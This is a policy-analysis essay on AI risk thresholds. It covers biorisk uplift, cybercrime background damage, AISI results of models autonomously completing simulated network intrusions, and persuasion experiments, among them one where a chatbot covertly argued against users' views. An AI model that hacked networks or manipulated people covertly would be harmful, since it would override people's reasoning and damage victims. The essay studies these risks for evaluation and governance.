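When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards as a precaution, without first establishing from an uplift multiple that the model was dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* quotes the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. This reverses the burden of proof, because the company needs evidence of safety to go without the safeguards even if uplift has not been shown.

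By July 2026 it had become routine for Anthropic to treat a model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, and to apply the matching safeguards, as it does with Claude Opus 5. It still examines closely whether a model could help create new kinds of weapon. According to *CB Threat Models*, the company concluded that Mythos Preview could not. The model tended to propose overcomplicated experiments and could not reliably tell workable plans from unworkable ones, and no participant in a trial based on a catastrophic scenario produced a fully viable plan.

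MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 System Card* recounts that Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Claude Mythos 5.1. The outside reviewers note that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. A ratio could not easily replace that work, because a control group without AI would almost never succeed.

### Doubling a very small risk

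The median forecaster puts the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent a year. A twofold threshold in biology limits the growth of that risk. Taken literally, doubling it adds 0.3 percentage points, so an epidemic would be expected about once in 170 years instead of once in 330. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would mean 300 more expected deaths a year worldwide.

One could argue that this increase is small and that a company restricting a useful model because of it is being too cautious. The forecasts give this view some support, because they suggest that doubling what novices can do should less than double the risk. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of people without it. With this fivefold uplift, the median forecast for a major outbreak rose from 0.3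 to 0.7 percent, slightly more than double. If smaller gains follow the same pattern, a twofold uplift would raise the risk by roughly half, to about 0.45 percent. Forecasts changed even less when the panel learned that the real trial had found no clear uplift. Among the 65 who answered again, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and 30 did not change their forecasts.

The other reading gives most weight to the worst outcomes. With an average of 300 deaths a year, nearly every year would bring none, and one might bring hundreds of thousands or many millions. Anthropic gives this as a reason for concentrating on biology, because a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to harm. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a central estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year if AI helps with both laboratory work and planning, with a 90 percent interval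 that extends to 305,000. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, the upper end would be close to a million.

Small annual chances also accumulate. At 0.3 percent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3 percent, and at the 1.5 percent that experts associated with more capable AI, it is about 14 percent. A society cannot adjust its safeguards by trial and error if the first error may kill millions. People who reason this way may refuse to accept a doubling of the risk, however low it was to begin with.

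Forecasters and experts disagree about how bad the worst case could be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which both groups estimated the chance that engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100. The generalist forecasters put it at 0.01 percent and the experts at 1 percent. For anyone who accepts the higher figure, the 100,000 deaths in the surveys understate the possible harm.

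Whether the increase is worth tolerating also depends on how easily people could prevent it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk was then 1.25 percent, but it fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies made their safeguards much harder to evade and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. This favours the cautious reading, because a society that can remove most of the added risk has less reason to accept it. But an AI company controls only the first of these measures, and such safeguards are hard to enforce on a model whose weights anyone can download.

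More uplift trials would not settle which reading is right, because they measure how much a model multiplies the risk, and the disagreement is about the background risk itself. For the quarter of forecasters who put that risk at 0.005 percent a year or less, doubling it adds at most five expected deaths a year if an outbreak kills 100,000 people. For the quarter who put it at 1 percent or more, doubling it adds at least 1,000. A company that restricts a model because it might double the risk is therefore assuming either that the background risk is near the upper end of that range or that the worst case is too severe to judge by expected deaths, even if it has never published an estimate of either.

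## What does the evidence show in cyber, where background harm is large?

In computer security, researchers can estimate the background risk by asking victims what they lost, which they can't do in biology. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates the damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That interval is wide, but it is narrower than the range of earlier estimates, which ran from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The highest, $22.5 trillion (more than a fifth of the world's economic output), came from a 2018 RAND model that applied the losses from about 900 unusually severe incidents to whole industries.

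### Where the $500 billion comes from

The GovAI figure has three parts. The first, about $200 billion, covers businesses and other institutions. In a UK government survey of 2,180 firms, 43 percent reported a breach or attack in the past year. About 16 percent of those suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That averages roughly $726 per UK firm, including those that weren't attacked. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to allow for firms' other incidents, then scaled it up to the whole British economy and to the world.

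The tripling is a guess, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The same calculation would give about $60 billion if only an affected firm's worst incident did any damage, and about $1.2 trillion if all of the roughly 20 attacks it faces in a year were as bad as the worst.

The second part, also about $200 billion, covers individuals. It uses a 2020 survey in which about 10,000 American adults reported losing an average of $49 each to six kinds of crime. The calculation assumes those six kinds make up 30 percent of cybercrime against individuals. By the report's count, that share had fallen to 14 percent by 2024 as other crimes, such as cryptocurrency fraud, grew. Using the newer share would raise the estimate of individual losses to about $440 billion.

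The last $100 billion is spending on protection. Market research firms put worldwide security spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues count half of a rough midpoint because they assume the other half pays for responding to attacks, which the business figure already includes. Since protection counts as damage, this part of the total goes up if AI frightens companies into buying better defences, even if the defences work.

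The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, harm to national security, victims' distress, and the suffering of people whom gangs hold in compounds and force to run scams. Lukosiute and colleagues think these harms could exceed the costs they counted.

### Small percentages of a large number

Background harm is so large here that AI could add a great deal of harm through a small percentage increase in cybercrime. The table shows the increase that would add a given amount of damage, for the central estimate and both ends of the interval.

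| Damage added in a year | If the background is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The top row is the low end of the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the bottom row matches the dollar figure in California's law. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that criminals could cause a 20 percent increase without any new kind of attack, by doing what they already do a little more efficiently. A company that waited for cybercrime to double would not act until annual damage had risen by $500 billion.

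It would also be hard to know when to stop waiting. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from complaints in 2024. If victims report a tenth of their losses, that implies about $630 billion worldwide, and if they report nine tenths, about $70 billion. If the reported share rose from 10 to 12 percent, recorded losses would grow by 20 percent even if crime stayed the same. Surveys avoid this problem but have others, such as small samples. Fewer than 80 large businesses gave cost figures in the British survey, so one very large company with unusually high losses could move the average.

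Repeating the same survey every year would help, since a constant error does not hide a trend. But the trend would still combine the effects of AI with those of everything else that changes. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on export controls, cites an International Monetary Fund finding that the size of extreme cyber losses quadrupled between 2017 and 2024, mostly before criminals had useful AI models. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in whom fraud operations hire. These would show whether criminals are using AI, but not how much additional damage it lets them do.

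### Worms and blackouts

Everyday crime is only one part of the domain. Two GovAI reports from July 2026 deal with much rarer attacks.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves and destroy or lock up data. The two best-known, WannaCry and NotPetya, both appeared in 2017, and the report estimates their damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. These estimates are uncertain, since GovAI's own March report mentions a high-end figure of $10 billion for WannaCry. Both attacks could have been far worse, because WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

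The main obstacle to more such attacks is that it is very hard to find a flaw in widely used software that lets a program take over machines without anyone clicking on anything. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya didn't have to find one, because they used tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and another group had leaked in April 2017. Both attacks followed within three months of the leak. Willingness seems to be less of an obstacle, since individual hackers regularly released worms from 1998 to 2005, when security was weaker.

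Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and forecasters, 17 to 21 in each round, to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to complete the hard step within three months, and that anyone could download the model, which had no safeguards. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. In a separate risk model in the report, expected damage rises by $1 billion to $10 billion a year. So tripling this risk could add a tenth or less of the expected damage that a 20 percent rise in ordinary cybercrime would add.

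The second report, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, concerns an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. GovAI estimates that the attackers would have to keep about 100 million people without power for about a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as the worst cyberattack on a grid so far. According to OT Security Notes (2026), hackers left about 225,000 customers in Ukraine without power for one to six hours in December 2015. If all of them lost power for the full six hours, the blackout GovAI describes would be about 12,000 times as large, which is roughly consistent with that figure.

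Unlike a worm attack, a blackout on this scale has no single hard step that AI could remove. The attackers would have to coordinate many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already be able to cause such a blackout, but fear of retaliation holds them back outside wartime. GovAI concludes that the scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards, because an AI that let less skilled groups carry it out would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere first. It considers grid attacks causing $10 billion in damage a more useful reference point.

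Nobody has a reliable probability for the large blackout. The insurance market Lloyd's published a similar scenario in 2015, in which 93 million people lose power, and Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's gave it a benchmark likelihood of 1 in 200. If that is an annual chance and the damage is GovAI's $100 billion, the expected damage is $500 million a year. For worms, spreading the cost of the two 2017 attacks over the ten years from 2017 to 2026 gives about $1.1 billion a year. Both figures are crude but good enough to show the differences in scale, though the people in GovAI's survey clearly expected more damage from worms than the historical average.

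| Kind of attack | Record so far | Rough background per year | Multiple of background that adds $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cybercrime | Constant | $500 billion | 1.02 |
| Data-damaging worms | Two very costly attacks in 2017 | $1.1 billion | 10 |
| Week-long blackout for 100 million people | None | $0.5 billion | 21 |

Background harm from everyday cybercrime is several hundred times that from worms, a gap at least as wide as the one between cybercrime and biology. The median forecast of epidemics implies at least 300 expected deaths a year, or about $2.5 billion at the value per life implied by GovAI's biology report. By this rough measure, worms and blackouts are closer to epidemics than to phishing in background harm, so a single adjustment for "cyber" would be wrong for most kinds of cyber risk.

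Rare attacks may also be becoming more common. In March 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. That August, the AI Safety Newsletter described news reports that Iranian hackers had broken into a British power plant and shut it down for four days in July. Shutting down one plant is far less serious than causing a national blackout, but the case suggests that some groups are less restrained than the most capable states seem to be.

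### When the harm comes in small pieces

The $1 billion threshold in California's law applies to single incidents, so it can miss harm spread over many small crimes. WannaCry only just reached that threshold, according to GovAI's July estimate. A gang would have to hit about 93,000 firms to do the same amount of damage at the average cost in the British survey. If each break-in counted as a separate incident, none would reach the threshold.

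A single disaster may deserve different treatment from many small losses, because banks and insurers can absorb many small losses and an AI company that sees criminals misusing its model can tighten the safeguards before the total gets large. Neither is true of a worm that does its damage in an afternoon. But this argument depends on somebody noticing the small losses and tracing them to the model, which the FBI and survey data show is hard to do.

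The European code of practice is less restrictive. It lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that developers must assess, and Lukosiute and colleagues think this could cover a large increase in smaller attacks as well as a single enormous attack.

An annual limit would capture spread-out harm, but background harm could already exceed it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one anonymous respondent who objected that cyberattacks already cost more per year than the study's catastrophic level, which the respondent gave as $20 billion. Cyber would have exceeded a limit on total harm before any AI model existed, so the limit would have to apply to the harm that AI adds, which nobody can read directly from the data.

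### What the models can do

Capability is easier to observe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The table covers successive models up to April 2026 and combines AISI's results with figures that Anterola and colleagues collected.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
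|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a smaller computing budget than the other models, so its score is not strictly comparable. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later doubled its completions, and lists three completions for GPT-5.5 instead of two.

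Eight months after the first completions, AISI needed a harder test. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes that test, Zero Energy, a network whose builders had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

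The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. AISI had already cautioned that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. A perfect score therefore does not mean that the public version of the model would usually get into a real company.

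For expected harm, the $50 cost may matter more than the perfect score. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers technically competent criminals who want money and are limited mainly by the human labour an attack requires. They do not need a reliable tool. If an attempt costs $50 and a success brings in $100,000, attacking is profitable at any success rate above one in 2,000. A cheap model that usually fails could therefore greatly increase the number of attempts, and testing whether it can complete a difficult cyber range would not detect this.

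### The same ability, two responses

The two models that first completed The Last Ones came out within about two weeks of each other, and their developers' rules treated them differently. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, as High in cyber. It added safeguards, set up a programme to give vetted users wider access, and published the results that had led to the classification. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and no threshold in its policy applied. Anthropic had put off deciding where to set a cyber threshold in an earlier version of the policy, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version.

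Anterola and colleagues use the case to argue for common thresholds. They compare Mythos Preview's six completions out of ten with GPT-5.5's two, but the six come from the later test, which makes it look as if the more dangerous model escaped stricter treatment. On the April figures the models differed by one run, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI judged their abilities to be similar. The April figures support the argument equally well, since similar models should not get different treatment because of a gap in one company's policy.

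Anthropic still acted cautiously without a threshold. It kept Mythos Preview from the general public and gave major software firms early access through an initiative called Project Glasswing so they could look for flaws in their own products. This response was arguably stricter than OpenAI's. But outsiders had no way to predict it, and would have had no way to object if Anthropic had decided otherwise.

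OpenAI's threshold describes abilities, so it also did not measure how much harm GPT-5.5 would add. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly criticizes cyber thresholds across the industry, which it says are typically not based on a specific account of who would attack whom and how.

### An attempt to put a figure on it

Anterola and colleagues do estimate the added harm, using the illustrative model that supplied the earlier phishing example. They take GovAI's $500 billion as the background and estimate that public access to a system as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of damage a year across ten kinds of attack. For ransom attacks on large companies, for example, they assume 5,000 extra attempts, of which 60 percent succeed, with each success costing $4 million, for a total of $12 billion.

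Hardly any of these inputs rest on direct evidence. The background figures are fitted to the $500 billion total, and the number of extra attempts is assumed. The 60 percent rate comes from the later test of Mythos Preview on AISI's range, where nobody was defending the network. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply estimates for the separate stages of such an attack, they get 8.4 percent. They acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it. Using the lower rate for the two kinds of attack it affects would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

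Other choices lower the figure. The higher success rates apply only to the extra attempts, which assumes that AI wouldn't help criminals who are already active. If existing attacks of the six less sophisticated kinds also succeeded at the higher rates, they would add another $96.5 billion, more than the original total.

The result also depends little on advanced hacking. In the model, an AI that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion of the $67.9 billion, through phishing, simple malicious software, fraudulent business emails and ransom attacks on small firms. AISI's test can reveal an important change in what models can do, but it does not measure the crimes that cause most of the estimated damage.

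Even if the background were only $100 billion, the lowest figure in GovAI's interval, the model would still give $13.6 billion of added harm, well above the $1 billion reference that Anterola and colleagues take from California's law. They note that the comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to single incidents and theirs is a total for the year.

### Defenders have the models too

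The $67.9 billion includes only what attackers gain. A model that can find software flaws for criminals can also find them for the companies that wrote the software. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recounts Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. A threshold that keeps such a model from the public may also keep it from people who would use it to prevent attacks, a drawback that the equivalent threshold in biology mostly lacks.

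Anterola and colleagues tested how much defence could matter by assuming that it cancelled part of the harm AI adds through simpler crimes, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. Cancelling half of that harm would lower the total AI adds from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion, and cancelling all of it would leave about $18 billion. Good defence could probably achieve more than this, because better spam filters and faster repairs would also stop attacks that criminals were already making without AI. A 14 percent cut in existing cybercrime would alone offset the full $67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues likewise accept that AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial.

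The benefit would not reach everyone equally. Large companies in rich countries account for most security spending, while small firms, hospitals, local governments and poorer countries may face the new attacks without the new defences. *Sovereign by necessity?* adds that a country cut off from advanced models would lose defensive ability just as the threat grew. Total damage could then fall while the least protected victims lost more than before.

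Defenders also need time, because finding a flaw helps only once the people who run the software have repaired it. Halstead and Righetti asked their panel about giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before a model's weights became public. The median respondent expected this to reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months would be long enough. Others argued that releasing the weights afterwards would undo much of the benefit.

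### A background that will not hold still

All of these estimates compare AI with a background measured some time ago. The $500 billion estimate, for example, uses a 2020 survey of individuals. AI abilities have changed much faster than these measurements have been updated. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

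By late 2026 there were signs that crime was changing too. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate in October was about eight times the spring rate.

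A jump of that size is visible even in poor data, whereas the 20 percent rise that would add $100 billion would not be. But the number of reports doesn't measure damage, and one widespread software flaw could produce hundreds of reports at once. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, though that doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

The NCSC's description of the attacks is more informative than the numbers. It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and it thought ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. This fits the view that AI has mainly affected the number of attempts so far. Many of the attackers were using cheap open models or buying illicit access to other models, so stricter thresholds for the newest models would have prevented only some of the rise. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's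 hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, after AISI published its December results, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

The change also makes a no-AI baseline harder to use, because a company that chooses one has to estimate how much cybercrime there would be without AI. Each month of AI-assisted attacks makes that estimate more difficult.

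## Can persuasion be given a threshold at all?

Researchers can at least measure losses from cybercrime in dollars, but persuasion has no comparable unit of harm. Fraud is the main exception because its victims lose a definite sum, though those losses already count as cybercrime. Most persuasion, from teaching to advertising, is also lawful, so nobody can estimate the background risk without first deciding which attempts to count.

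Experiments on persuasion usually measure a change in opinion, willingness to sign a petition or the amount of money donated. None of these is easy to convert into a measure of harm. PsyPost describes an American trial in which a conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot moved voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. A voter who moves from 80 to 76 probably still votes the same way, while one who moves from 52 to 48 may switch, so researchers cannot tell from the average shift how many votes changed. Even if they knew the number, supporters of different candidates would disagree about whether the change was harmful.

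One way around this disagreement is to look at how someone persuades. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion instead offers evidence that the person can examine and reject. On this view, manipulation always does "process harm", because it disregards the person's right to decide for themselves. It does "outcome harm" only if it works and the resulting change is against the person's interests. Unlike a limit on outcome harm, a limit on process harm may not require a way to measure harm.

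### How developers have treated persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It rated a model "Low" if the model was as persuasive as a low-quality article, "Medium" if it matched a reputable newspaper's opinion piece or a conversation with a typical person, "High" if it matched a "country-wide change agent", and "Critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The main concern was that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, and a model could supply it for almost nothing.

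This scale compared models with people but did not measure harm, and the gap between Medium and High was very wide. A model that out-argues champion debaters is clearly more persuasive than a typical person. It is much harder to test whether it matches someone who can change a country, because that person's influence also comes from an audience, a reputation and an organisation.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed its persuasion category. It said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not meet its criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI pointed in particular to its definition of severe harm, which covers only mass casualties and enormous economic losses. A manipulated election might cause neither, so this definition can exclude it however serious people think it is.

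OpenAI now relies on rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue or as a matter for its usage rules.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google argues against very costly security for models that reach it, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself in other ways. This argument would apply much less well to a pandemic.

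Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. In a study with 610 people, some talked with a model instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Researchers then compared the two groups' changes in opinion and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

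Akbulut and colleagues at Google extended this method to nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, while the other had a hidden goal but no such instructions. On public policy, both versions were more effective than the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between them. On health, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. Results differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between countries, so a model's score in one setting may be a poor guide to its influence elsewhere.

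These scores also do not separate manipulation from good argument, since a person might change their mind because of either or both. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. A model that convinced people with accurate facts could therefore score highly on a test for harmful manipulation.

The same problem affects Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assessed 18 models in July 2025. It used a green zone for routine release, a yellow zone for controlled release with stronger safeguards, and a red zone for models whose development or release should stop. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, while none reached it for cyberattacks. The laboratory counted a significant shift in the opinions of people or other models as successful persuasion and manipulation. By that standard, a chatbot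 that explains things well could easily fall in the yellow zone.

Developers still disagree about whether to include persuasion. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity, whereas OpenAI and Meta have no persuasion threshold. The choice does not depend only on how persuasive a developer's models are. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145. They found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Yet Anthropic's 2025 policy had no persuasion threshold.

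### Compared with whom?

Chen and colleagues also found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Human persuaders are a more demanding comparison because they can answer a person's objections, unlike a fixed advertisement or Google's flashcards, which are in effect fixed too.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. They did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

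The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some prepared extensively. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

In the table, the last column divides the AI's total effect by that of the human persuaders.

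| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's additional effect (95% interval) | AI's effect as a multiple of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | 2.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | 1.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | 1.6 |

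The AI's effect compared with a neutral chat was about 13 points throughout. That same effect would cross a threshold of twice the human effect if the AI were compared with ordinary people, but not with any of the other groups. If the comparison is with no persuasion, there is no multiple to calculate.

The relevant comparison depends on what the AI would replace. If a campaign switches from canvassers to AI, the added influence is the difference between their effects. But a group that could never afford to pay people to hold a million conversations would hold none of them without AI, so the full 13 points are added influence, even if a champion debater could have achieved most of that effect in each conversation.

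How a company deploys a model also matters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters and coached them for about eight hours using the AI that had beaten them. They also tested a version of the AI limited to human speed and length. The normal AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7), but the limited one tied with them (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The same model could therefore pass or fail a persuasion test depending on the length and speed of its replies, although shorter and slower replies would make it less useful.

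Much of the advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims the AI makes. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when limited. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were poor at noticing which were false. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether a model informed people or misled them.

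In the fourth experiment, people talked with an AI or one of 18 canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6), so the AI was more than three times as effective. Most people would consider the extra donations a benefit, but the same increase would have been a loss if the money had gone to a sham charity.

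These effects faded. Among 2,782 people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months. A conversation just before a vote could matter much more than the same conversation months earlier.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

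These experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Outside a study, a message must first reach people and then convince them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which compares the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with the cost of ordinary campaigning.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested both steps in a field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice input. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight more weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income,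 a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| Treatment | Shift in the share supporting a $1,500 monthly payment, in the intended direction | 95% interval | People in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 1 percentage point | −1.6 to 3.7 | 2,566 |
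| One open conversation | 21 percentage points | 16.9 to 24.9 | 1,406 |

The interval for covert argument includes zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely statistically significant under the planned one-sided test. The open conversation moved opinion about ten times as far on that scale.

One reason for the difference was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject. This happened even though the researchers chose a topic connected to work and money, and added economic news and suggested topics when too few people had seen the message. Political conversations seem to be rare in ordinary use too. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in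 the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

But the message also had little effect on the people it reached, shifting their opinions by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks about basic income typically totalled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, which shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240). Hidden persuasion can therefore be more effective when its topic is the main subject of the conversation.

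The 21 points probably overstate the lasting difference, because the researchers measured them immediately after the conversation. If the effect faded as much as the one in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 3 points would remain several months later. The two studies use different scales, though, and nobody knows how quickly the covert effect would fade.

A persuasion test before release would probably resemble the open conversation. It could give a company a good estimate of what a determined persuader could do with a willing listener, but a poor estimate of how much a chatbot would influence its users in everyday life.

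### When one point matters

Suppose two elections each have 10 million voters, and an AI campaign persuades 1% of voters in each to switch from candidate A to candidate B. These figures are invented.

| Contest | Before the campaign | After 100,000 voters switch | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | A 5,500,000, B 4,500,000 | A 5,400,000, B 4,600,000 | A, as before |
| Close | A 5,040,000, B 4,960,000 | A 4,940,000, B 5,060,000 | B instead of A |

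The model is equally persuasive in both contests, but it changes the result of only one. If the campaign could reach only a fifth of the voters, 20,000 would switch and A would win the close contest too. If A's campaign used an equally effective model, the two effects might cancel out.

The number of close contests matters here much as background risk does in other domains. A one-point shift from A to B reverses any contest that A would have won by less than two points. If five of a country's 100 elections fell in that range, the shift would change five results, and if 20 did, it would change 20. A company cannot learn this number by testing its model, and when it releases the model, it may not know which contests will be close.

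The company would also have to decide whether a changed result was harmful. An AI could swing the election to B by correcting a false rumour about B, which would leave voters better informed, or by inventing a scandal about A, which would be a serious wrong. If the company judged harm by which candidate won, it would be taking sides in the election.

### A threshold or rules for use

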